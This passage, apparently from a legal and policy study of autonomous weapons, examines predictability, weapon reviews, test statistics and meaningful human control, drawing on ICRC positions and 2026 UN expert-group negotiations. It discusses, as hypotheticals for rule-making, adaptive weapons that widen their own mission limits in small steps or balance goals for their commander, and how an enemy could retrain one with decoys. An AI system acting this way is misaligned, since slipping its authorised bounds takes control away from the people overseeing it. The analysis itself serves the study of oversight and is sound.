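When a commander weighs the patients' lives against the value of destroying the radar before launch, she relies on a forecast of what the weapon will do over the next two hours. A weapon that adapts may not behave as forecast. Some surprises would raise no legal problem, such as an approach to the radar from the north when she expected the south. But if the weapon attacks an airport's weather radar, she may have broken the law, and the weapon itself may have been unlawful from the start.

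### Three kinds of predictability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel separated several things that people mean when they call a military AI system predictable:

- Its mechanism is predictable if it performs a task as well and as consistently as it did in testing. Holland Michel calls this technical predictability.
- Its single actions are predictable if people can anticipate each thing it will do on a mission. He calls this operational predictability.
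- Its effects are predictable if people can anticipate the results of using it, such as what it will destroy and whom it will hurt.

Autonomous systems nearly always lack some operational predictability. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Even if the drone works flawlessly, nobody can list its turns beforehand because the layout of the tunnels is unknown.

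A weapon can be predictable in one way and unpredictable in another:

| Weapon | Mechanism | Single actions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked pressure mine | Predictable | Predictable: it explodes when someone steps on it | Unpredictable: the victim may be a soldier tomorrow or a child in ten years |
| Radar weapon that plans its own route over sea where the only ships are enemy warships | Predictable | Unpredictable: nobody knows the route | Predictable: it destroys a warship's radar or nothing |
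| Radar weapon that learns new kinds of target in flight over a town | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The weapon over the sea is much more complicated than the mine and may surprise its user every few minutes, but these surprises do not affect anyone the law protects. Distinction and proportionality concern what an attack hits and whom it harms, so an unexpected route matters legally only if it changes either, for instance by taking the weapon over a school it might crash into.

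### The case against weapons that change after activation

The law of war prohibits some weapons because no user could aim them properly. Lawyers often cite the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit London but not a particular factory in London. The ICRC applies the same prohibition to autonomous weapons that learn. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.
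2. Nobody intervenes after activation, so users must judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.
3. A weapon whose functioning changes after activation may apply force in circumstances and ways that its user did not foresee, so the user's judgement does not cover those strikes.
4. So such a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC reaches the same conclusion about weapons that are too opaque for people to understand, predict or explain their output. It compares using one to firing blind. It also worries about complex swarms, in which drones that respond to each other may do things that none would do alone. A commander could describe such a swarm's behaviour only with probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that she could anticipate its effects well enough.

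A lawful weapon can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of using an autonomous weapon that seeks a type of military troop carrier in an area where the user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The ICRC adds that activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is also an indiscriminate attack. On this view, the commander breaks the law if she launches the radar weapon without finding out whether a weather radar could set it off, even if the weapon happens to find a military radar first. She also needs to know how darkness, bad weather and deception affect its sensors, just as the user of a laser-guided bomb needs to know whether smoke would block the laser.

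Showing that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature is harder, because the prohibition applies to the weapon wherever anyone uses it. The ICRC asks whether users could comply with the law in all of the weapon's normal or expected circumstances. In 2013, Michael Schmitt argued for a narrower prohibition, under which even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in places without civilians, such as a remote desert or a stretch of ocean far from shipping routes.

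Suppose the radar weapon learns in flight but carries fuel for only 50 kilometres, and a navy launches it at a warship 300 kilometres from the nearest civilian. Whatever the weapon learns, it cannot reach a civilian. Schmitt would consider this possible use enough to save the weapon from a complete prohibition. The ICRC's answer would depend on whether the navy normally used the weapon there or also expected to fly it over ports. The argument is therefore much stronger against using learning weapons near civilians than against the weapons themselves. But prohibiting the weapons would have a practical advantage, because a military that owns a weapon designed for the open sea may be tempted to use it over a port.

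### Artillery also works by probabilities

An obvious reply to the argument about limiting effects is that no weapon has certain effects. If a gun's errors spread evenly around its aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the probability that a shell lands within a distance r is

P(r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/c)²)

where c is the distance within which half the shells land. For a gun with a c of 100 metres, 94% of shells land within 200 metres and 99.8% within 300. The commander cannot predict where any one shell will fall, but she can predict the pattern, and armies fire such guns lawfully every day.

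A weapon is not unlawful merely because its behaviour can be described only with probabilities, and the ICRC's remarks on swarms are too hasty if they mean otherwise. But an attack can be unlawful if the weapon is too unlikely to hit its target. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb. Each rocket scattered 288 bomblets and, at the range from which his forces fired, could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. The judges found that the rockets were incapable of hitting specific targets.

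The law does not set a maximum error. In 2011, the judges at the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina assumed that shells landing more than 200 metres from any military target were evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges rejected that figure in 2012 because nothing in the evidence supported it.

An autonomous weapon's errors also have a different pattern from a gun's. A gun's errors cluster around the aim point, so an officer can draw a circle on a map and check what is inside it, but the radar weapon's errors cluster around things that resemble its target. An airport with the wrong kind of weather radar could attract every weapon the commander launches, even if it is six kilometres from the nearest military radar. If the software is frozen, engineers can measure which signals it mistakes for the target's, and the commander can look for their sources. If the software changes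 how it identifies radars during the flight, it may start to make mistakes the engineers never measured.

The comparison with artillery therefore answers critics who demand certainty, but gives little help to a weapon with an unknown pattern of errors.

### Soldiers surprise their commanders too

Commanders regularly send out people whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A patrol with orders to destroy the radar might also find it in a hospital courtyard, and its leader might respond in a way his commander did not expect. Soldiers also learn in the field, and a soldier who changes how he recognises decoys does not need a new legal review. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate made a similar point in the GGE debate of 3 September 2026, saying that no complex system, including a human operator, can guarantee predictability.

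The objection works against any standard of perfect foresight. The ICRC does not quite set one, because it asks users to account for changes they could reasonably foresee. "Every possible strike" then means every strike that a careful user would think of. It is difficult to say how unlikely an unlawful strike must be before she may disregard it, and the law gives no figure for that either.

But soldiers, unlike weapons, have legal duties. When the patrol leader finds the hospital, he must call off the attack if it would be unlawful, so his commander does not have to judge the situation in the courtyard in advance. If a weapon goes alone, nobody there has that duty, so someone must have made that judgement beforehand.

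Schmitt and Marco Sassòli would answer that the commander can account for it by choosing a weapon that handles courtyards properly. She would not need to foresee this hospital if she had good reason to believe that the weapon does not strike near any hospital. She would then be judging the weapon's policy rather than each of its strikes. This is a serious alternative to the claim that users must judge every strike when they activate the weapon. It also makes adaptation look less threatening, because the weapon might keep to its policy by composing a new plan. The ICRC would not accept the policy as sufficient by itself, because it thinks technical features cannot replace the user's own precautions.

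The alternative test still requires the commander to predict that the weapon's policy on hospitals will hold wherever it finds one, though she no longer has to predict what it will find. A weapon that may change that policy in flight fails both tests.

### Learning within limits

A weapon might learn things that don't change what it may strike, such as how far ahead of a moving truck to aim or how its wings behave in icy air. William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, suggested in 2018 that learning to detect civilians more reliably would be acceptable, while a system that could loosen the limits derived from targeting law would not. For cases between these two, he wanted tests of exactly how the weapon's learning is limited.

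Engineers can make this distinction precise. Let S₀ be the set of situations in which the weapon would strike at the moment of activation, and Sₜ the set in which it would strike after learning for a time t. The learning is safely bounded if Sₜ always lies inside S₀:

Sₜ ⊆ S₀

The weapon may then learn to withhold strikes it would originally have made, but not to make new ones. A simple way to enforce this is to keep a frozen copy of the original targeting program on board and require both it and the learned program to approve each strike, so that the learned program can only veto. If the commander has judged every strike in S₀ to be lawful, subject to the changes she could reasonably foresee, she has also judged every strike that the weapon can make later. The ICRC's third premise fails for such a weapon, because the weapon's functioning changes but her judgement still covers all its strikes.

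The bound has a loophole when the commander has judged the overall risk instead of each strike. Suppose her search area contains four decoys and one real radar, which is in the hospital courtyard, and the weapon strikes whichever it finds first. If it is equally likely to find any of the five first, the chance of a strike in the courtyard is 20%. Now suppose the weapon learns to recognise decoys, so it passes over all four and always strikes the real radar. The chance of a strike in the courtyard has risen to 100%, even though the weapon has gained no new targets.

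Under the ICRC's strict test, the commander should never have launched a weapon that might make an unlawful strike in the courtyard, so the learning makes no difference. But if she launched it because she judged an unlawful strike unlikely, her estimate is now wrong by a factor of five. Bounded learning therefore fits best with a strict rule about what users must judge beforehand, though its supporters might expect the opposite.

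Allowing a weapon to learn only in ways that make it less likely to strike also removes much of the military benefit of learning. An army would most like its weapons to learn when the enemy introduces a new radar or changes the pulses of an old one, and a weapon limited in this way could not start attacking radars with the new pulses. Letting it add those pulses to its target profile would allow the kind of change that its user has not judged.

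A prohibition only on weapons that learn would also fail to cover a language-model agent whose settings are fixed but whose behaviour changes as it adds to its notes. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule avoids this gap by prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whatever the technical cause.

### What states have said about predictability

The GGE's 2026 drafts dealt with effects and mechanisms in separate paragraphs. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". Paragraph 39(c) required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC argued that the two paragraphs together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

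Paragraph 32 applies to the weapon's effects, not its route, but its wording is ambiguous. The natural reading is that users must be able both to anticipate the effects and to limit them. A government could argue, however, that the paragraph covers only weapons whose effects users can neither anticipate nor limit. On that reading, a learning weapon far out at sea would be lawful because its distance from land limits its effects, even if nobody can anticipate them.

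The four terms in paragraph 39(c) caused more trouble. The University of Nottingham's representative offered definitions on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript:

- Traceability means recording and keeping what a weapon took in, put out and did, so that people can reconstruct it.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the effects people anticipated.
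- Predictability means that people can reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability means that people can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

A weapon can have one of these qualities without the others. If the radar weapon dives on every weather radar it detects, it is predictable but unreliable. If it keeps perfect records of a bizarre decision, the decision is traceable but may still be impossible to explain.

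Earlier in the week, Utrecht University's representative, also speaking for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had questioned the use of such labels. According to another United Nations transcript, the representative said that no treaty on the law of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but that several duties presuppose it. For example, nobody can assess whether an attack would be disproportionate without being able to foresee its effects. On this view, paragraph 32 already required predictability, since anticipating effects means predicting them. Traceability was the least developed of the four ideas, and Utrecht suggested requiring states to keep operational logs. The United Kingdom said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning.

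By 3 September, the revised draft no longer included the word "explainable", and Chile, Peru, Pakistan and others regretted its removal. The United Nations transcript of that day also records that the United States preferred to delete paragraph 39(c), and that Israel agreed, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law. Turkey wanted a word such as "reasonably" before "predictable". Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law without being able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The chair set the paragraph aside for informal talks. He did the same with paragraph 32, after the United States raised technical concerns and Russia proposed adding a list of risks that the group had agreed in 2019.

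Explainability probably matters less to the legality of a single strike than its supporters suggest. A commander must know what her weapon will hit, but she could know that from long experience without being able to explain the software. An explanation does help her predict what the weapon will do in places where nobody has tested it. If she knows that it responds only to radar pulses, she can work out, without a test, that it will ignore a hospital.

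The states adopted the final report by consensus the next day. Presenting it the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the elements included prohibitions and a range of measures to reduce risk, which rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability by name. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It therefore makes sense to treat the July wording as evidence of what many states wanted, and the chair's more general formula as the safer description of what they all accepted.

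In the draft of 3 September, the chair removed an earlier paragraph 34 that had covered making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring prohibited weapons. Without it, even if the rule on effects is strong, the elements would restrict the use of an unpredictable weapon, including one that learns, but not its manufacture. Several delegations, including Germany's, said they would raise the matter again in future negotiations.

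It is uncertain whether any of this will become binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the convention's review conference in November 2026. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, any prohibition on unpredictable weapons has to come from the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

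### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

States are supposed to apply those existing rules before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not prescribe a procedure. Only a handful of states are known to carry out such reviews. One is the United States, which has not joined the protocol but began its reviews before the protocol existed.

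Reviewers of a rifle mainly check the weapon itself, for instance whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. They don't have to ask whether it will recognise a surrender, because the soldier who fires it must do that. An autonomous weapon's software performs some of the soldier's tasks, so reviewers also have to examine whether the weapon lets its users comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They need help from engineers, and they have to choose a standard of reliability. Lawyers disagree about whether such a weapon should be at least as reliable as a trained human operator or more reliable than one.

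Weapons that learn in the field pose a further problem, because they may change between the lawyers' review and their use by a commander. To approve such a weapon permanently, the lawyers would have to anticipate everything it might encounter, how each encounter might change it, and everything it might then do. That is probably impossible unless the weapon's learning is very tightly limited.

One solution is to repeat the review. The ICRC considers this obligatory whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, because a state must review a modified weapon anew. But the changed weapon may attack someone before it is reviewed again. To prevent that, each review must cover both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Repeated review therefore works only for a weapon whose learning is bounded or stops between reviews.

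Reviewing weapons that keep learning is also difficult in practice. If an army has 200 drones and each learns from its own flights, it soon has 200 different weapons, and reviewers would need access to all of them during a war. Software could report its own changes and trigger a review when they become large enough, but someone would have to set that threshold, and even a small change in a network's settings can greatly alter its behaviour in an unusual scene.

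| Arrangement | What the reviewers approve | What the user knows at activation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen software | The version that will fly | The weapon will apply the rule that engineers tested | The enemy can learn its weaknesses |
| Bounded learning | The starting version and the limit on learning | No strike will fall outside the limit | The weapon cannot learn to recognise new targets |
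| Renewed review | The present version and any changes before the next review | Lawyers have approved the current behaviour | Reviews may be slower than the changes |

Armies can combine these arrangements. A weapon could record data during a mission without changing its rule. Engineers would then retrain the software, reviewers would examine the new version, and the next weapon would fly with that version frozen. The commander could judge its possible strikes before activation, and the army would still learn from experience. This seems the best option, as long as the reviews are quick. Russian jamming ruined the accuracy of Excalibur shells in about six weeks, so an army whose reviews took three months would always be using software that the enemy had already learned to defeat.

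States disagree about how much change should trigger a new review. The GGE's draft asked for reviews of modifications that changed a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The United Kingdom proposed limiting reviews to modifications with a "material impact", because reviewers already know that standard, according to the earlier United Nations transcript. Ukraine's delegate supported keeping a separate rule for modified weapons. On the day before the report's adoption, the United States said it could not accept the provision, according to the later United Nations transcript. The British delegate also noticed that the wording called for a review of whether the modification itself complied with the law, although reviewers need to know whether people can still use the modified weapon lawfully.

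### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Reviewers rely heavily on tests, and it is easy to read too much into a good result. Suppose engineers run 3,000 independent trials of the radar weapon and record no wrongful strikes. If each trial has a probability p of a wrongful strike, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability at 5%:

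(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 0.1%, an army that flew 1,000 missions would make one wrongful strike on average, and would have a 63% chance of making at least one. The engineers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million.

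The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 flights over each of 30 staged courtyards. If failures are caused by something about the courtyard, such as the colour of its walls, the weapon will tend to fail on every flight over a given courtyard or on none. The engineers have then in effect tested only 30 situations, and the upper limit on the proportion of courtyards where the weapon would fail is about 9.5%. Running the same simulation another million times would not reduce that limit.

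Above all, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the engineers tested in open country, and 1% of real missions lead to a hospital, the 3,000 trials provide no evidence about that 1%. The weapon could fail every time there, which could make its overall failure rate about 1.1%, eleven times the reported limit. The GGE's delegates also argued over this point. In the earlier United Nations transcript, Utrecht University objected that the draft no longer required testing in "variable" environments, and proposed that the tests represent the weapon's expected conditions of use. This would help with hospitals, which reviewers can expect, but not with a danger that nobody has thought of.

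If the engineers change the software, the old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. A weapon that keeps what it learns from each mission may never accumulate 3,000 trials of the same version.

Learning that lasts for only one mission is easier to test than learning that carries over to the next. Engineers can start every trial with the same version, let it learn for two hours and then reset it. The weapon's rule changes during the trial, but the procedure for changing it stays fixed, so a series of trials without failures is evidence about the whole procedure. This weakens the claim that learning always makes the weapon in use different from the one reviewed.

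But the engineers then have to test sequences of events instead of single scenes, and there are vastly more sequences than scenes. If the weapon can distinguish only ten kinds of signal, a mission with twelve signals already has a trillion possible sequences. In war, the enemy also chooses part of the sequence. By switching decoys on and off in the right order, it could train the weapon to treat real radars as harmless, or to treat the pulses of a civilian radar as the mark of a target.

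## Human control over a weapon that adapts

An enemy who can change what the radar weapon strikes by switching decoys on and off has some control over it, and the commander has less than she thinks. Almost every government says that people must stay in control of autonomous weapons, but governments mean different things by control. In the GGE in September 2025, Pakistan's delegation distinguished human judgement from human control, as *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, explains. Human judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. The commander may correctly judge that bombing the hospital would be wrong but have no way to stop a drone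 that is about to do it.

### Four accounts of control

In a 2016 briefing paper for the states meeting in Geneva, the political theorist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 listed conditions for "meaningful human control". The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings. People must be able to judge, act and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

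A radar weapon with a simple target profile is fairly predictable, since it will dive on anything that emits the right pulses. But the commander's information about the surroundings is wrong, because her map shows a warehouse where the hospital is, and nobody can intervene without a communications link. The weapon therefore fails the conditions for human control. It would fail them even if it recognised the hospital and flew away, because they concern what people know and can do.

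The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does. A commander has a reason not to kill patients in a hospital, for example. A weapon that recognises the hospital and leaves tracks that reason even if nobody is watching, whereas one that would strike whether or not patients were present does not, even if it hits only soldiers for a year. Tracing is harder to satisfy with the more capable weapon, because the commander knows the mission but perhaps not the planning software, and the engineers know the software but not the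 mission.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2021 that no single level of control suits every weapon. They used a scale that goes back to the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
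5. A program selects and attacks the target with no person involved.

They wanted the first two levels to be the default. States would have to agree on any exceptions, which would depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. The radar weapon without a link is at level 5 on this scale, however carefully the commander drew the box. An exception would be easier to defend over the open sea than over a town.

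The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, rewritten in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy, describes "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. What is enough varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A commander arguably exercises such judgement when she sets the area where the weapon may operate and launches it, so a weapon with no communications link to its operator could comply with the directive.

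The table applies the four accounts to three versions of the weapon over the courtyard.

| Account | Matches pulses, no link | Recognises hospitals and plans around them, no link | Matches pulses, live video and a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails, because nobody can step in | Fails for the same reason, and is harder to predict | Could pass if the operator has enough time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails, because it ignores the patients | Could pass if someone understands both weapon and mission | Could pass, because the operator can respond to the patients |
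| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 4, so only as an agreed exception |
| US directive | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass |

The accounts differ most on the weapon in the middle column. Tracking comes closest to what the commander wants from this weapon. However, while she can easily check whether she has a working link, she can't check before launch whether the weapon will track her reasons in a place where nobody has tested it.

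"Appropriate" is a vague word, but the United States is not alone in wanting flexibility. Much of the GGE favoured "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records Brazil explaining, much as the United States does, that the requirements vary with the system, the environment and the mission. The main dispute is over the word "control". Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that at the March 2026 session the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A commander could exercise judgement and care at launch and still be unable to act on what she learns ten minutes later.

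The choice between "control" and "judgement" may also affect what companies have promised. Varella quotes the reported terms of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, under which its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the policy requires only human judgement, that promise may rule out very little.

### Limits and live supervision

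People can control a weapon by setting limits before activation, by supervising it afterwards, or both. The ICRC told the GGE that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", because an air-defence weapon has only seconds to respond and nobody could usefully intervene. Bangladesh worried instead that indirect control would become merely "remote or procedural".

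This dispute explains a long argument about word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgement" to "human judgement and control" because it thought people might read the older phrase as a demand for continuous supervision. Britain also supported the change, saying that a weapon needs other controls besides human ones. A program that keeps a drone inside its box would be one example. Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

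The drafts did not require supervision. Under the December 2025 text of the CCW GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone with no communications link and a two-hour self-destruct timer would satisfy that measure.

Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search reduce the chance that it will encounter something that would make a strike unlawful. Suppose, for illustration, that such things turn up on average once an hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. If the commander's weapon searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If she halves both the area and the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Limits are unusually useful against unforeseen circumstances because they reduce the risk even if she doesn't know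 whether the weapon will encounter a hospital, a school trip or something she has never thought of.

The ICRC noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration. The chair's suggestions had also dropped an explicit reference to the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. A limit of one strike may be the most valuable limit a commander can set, because it caps the damage from a mistake she learns about only after the explosion.

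Limits on where a weapon may operate do not protect a hospital that is already inside the permitted area. A human supervisor can call off an attack on the hospital if she has a link to the weapon, enough time and some reason to doubt its choice of target. Suppose the weapon's dive takes 20 seconds. The picture reaches her two seconds late, she needs 12 seconds to understand it, and she must send the order to pull up at least five seconds before impact. That leaves her one second to spare, so if two weapons dive at once, she will probably stop only one of them.

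Requiring the operator's approval before each dive removes most of the time pressure, since the weapon can circle while she thinks. It also prevents a strike if she doesn't reply or the link breaks, but this lets an enemy with a good jammer prevent every strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot batteries in Iraq had human supervisors, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made the final decision to fire but had very little time to question the software. Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

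Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second case in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The crew's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to readiness, intending to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic-firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer was exercising control, but she misunderstood what her order would do in that mode.

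A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Both the software and the training were suited to a heavy missile attack, in which such trust makes sense. In this war, however, Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it classified 99.99% of the friendly flights correctly.

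The task force recommended involving operators more. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews for the US Army, doubted that adding a person is enough. He argued in 2017 that people are poor at monitoring a system that nearly always works, and that an effective supervisor needs expertise that takes long training to develop.

### Who trusts the machine too much

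Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public who were not under fire, so the experiment cannot establish how large the effect is in a Patriot crew. The pattern is still a concern for armies, because a two-day course on a new weapon might turn a sceptical operator into an overconfident one.

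Horowitz also oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

A weapon that makes its own plans is also harder to supervise because its faults are harder to recognise. When a simple weapon does something unexpected, the operator has reason to suspect a fault. An adaptive weapon often does unexpected things, and most of them are sensible, so if it turns towards a hospital, the operator may assume that it has found a better route.

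### Does adaptation defeat control?

The trouble with supervision suggests a more general argument:

1. Adaptation is valuable because it lets a weapon act well in situations for which nobody planned.
2. People control a weapon only to the extent that they have planned what it will do.
3. So the more valuable a weapon's adaptation is, the less control people have over it.

Premise 2 is too strong. A driver who follows satellite navigation around a closed road has not planned the detour, but still controls where the journey ends. Similarly, the commander does not need to plan the weapon's path around the hospital, but she does need good reason to believe that it will attack only what she wants attacked and cause no more harm than she accepts.

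On the tracking account, adaptation can even increase control. A pressure mine does what its designer planned but doesn't respond to anyone's reasons, while a weapon that breaks off its attack because of the patients does what the commander would want. Roff and Moyes could answer that if she doesn't know how the weapon will behave near a hospital and can't intervene, its good behaviour is luck rather than her doing. That objection seems right for an untested weapon, but much less convincing if she chose the weapon because it had spared hospitals in many varied tests.

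The argument is stronger where the commander's own reasons conflict. She wants the radar destroyed before tonight's raid and she wants the patients to live, but she may never have considered how to weigh one against the other. Until she decides, the weapon has no definite preference to track, and if its software strikes a balance anyway, it makes the decision for her. So a weapon might reasonably choose its own means to an end that she has made clear, but should break off the attack or ask her when her ends conflict. This would work only if the software could recognise the conflict, and a weapon over the courtyard would first have to recognise the hospital.

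Good performance can also weaken control gradually. If the weapon performs well on 50 missions, the commander may let it operate in a larger area each time, until she is relying on it in places quite unlike those where she learned to trust it.

### Only a human may change the mission

Even well-chosen limits give a commander no control if the weapon can rewrite them. Under the December 2025 text, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified" without human intervention. This applies to changes that come from machine learning during a mission. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January 2026 consultation objected to the word "significantly".

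A rule that restricts only significant changes can let a weapon move far beyond its original limits in small steps. Suppose a weapon operates in a box ten kilometres on each side and widens each side by 1% every minute, which does not count as significant. After two hours each side is about 33 kilometres long (10 × 1.01^120), and the box covers nearly eleven times the original area, although no single step broke the rule. Drafters could avoid this by measuring every change from the limits set at activation. They would still have to decide how large a change counts as significant, and even an extra hundred metres can matter a great deal if it contains a hospital.

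Later drafts changed the wording. According to Hankyoreh 21, the June 2026 version covered a weapon's targets as well as its mission parameters, and barred substantial changes unless a human made or approved them. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, summarised the measure as ensuring that only a human can change the targets or mission parameters. Two days later, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that he now used "material" throughout because he found terms like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

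"Material" is an improvement, since lawyers normally use it for anything that would affect a decision, however small. Extending the box five kilometres over empty sea might be immaterial. But to judge which changes are material, the weapon would have to work out which facts matter, and its ability to do that is in doubt. A flat ban on changes would be easier to enforce, because a separate program can apply limits such as area and time as hard constraints.

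American policy comes close to a flat ban on a weapon extending its own engagements. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. These rules give a weapon less freedom than the American objection in Geneva to the word "control" might suggest.

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey put on record its reading of the measure, which by then was paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself autonomously, as long as it stays within parameters "previously authorized by a human being".

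This reading is sensible, because a rule against changing limits does not forbid acting within them. But "self-protection" needs care. If a missile launcher fires at the radar weapon, dodging the missile is navigation, but attacking the launcher would add a target type that the commander never authorised.

Under this reading, human control also depends on how wide the limits are. If a commander authorised attacks on any military target, anywhere in the country, until the fuel ran out, her weapon would never change its parameters, because it would have almost nothing left to change. She could also write the change into the order by telling the weapon to search for two hours, or three if no radar has appeared. The weapon would then search for the extra hour without modifying anything. A rule about who may change the limits is therefore useful only alongside a rule that keeps them narrow.

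Turkey was commenting on a draft, and the measure seems not to have survived. Hankyoreh 21 compared the June text with the final report, made public on 14 September, and found that the final version no longer had the rule on mission parameters, the limit on the number of engagements, or the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a *Washington Post* report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the last 15 hours of talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the same report, adds that a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI was also dropped.

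Citing paragraph 36(d) as agreed by states would therefore be a mistake. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he described a requirement of control and human judgement and measures for exercising it, but did not mention a rule on mission parameters. The rule is still a useful test of what a weapon should be allowed to do, and future drafts are likely to start from it.

### Four adjustments

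The table applies the rule to four things that the radar weapon might do without asking anyone.

| Adjustment | Does it change the commander's limits? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a new route | No, if the route stays inside the box | The weapon could crash into a school on the way |
| Attack another radar | No, if the radar is inside the box and the weapon still has its one strike | The other radar could be the one beside the hospital |
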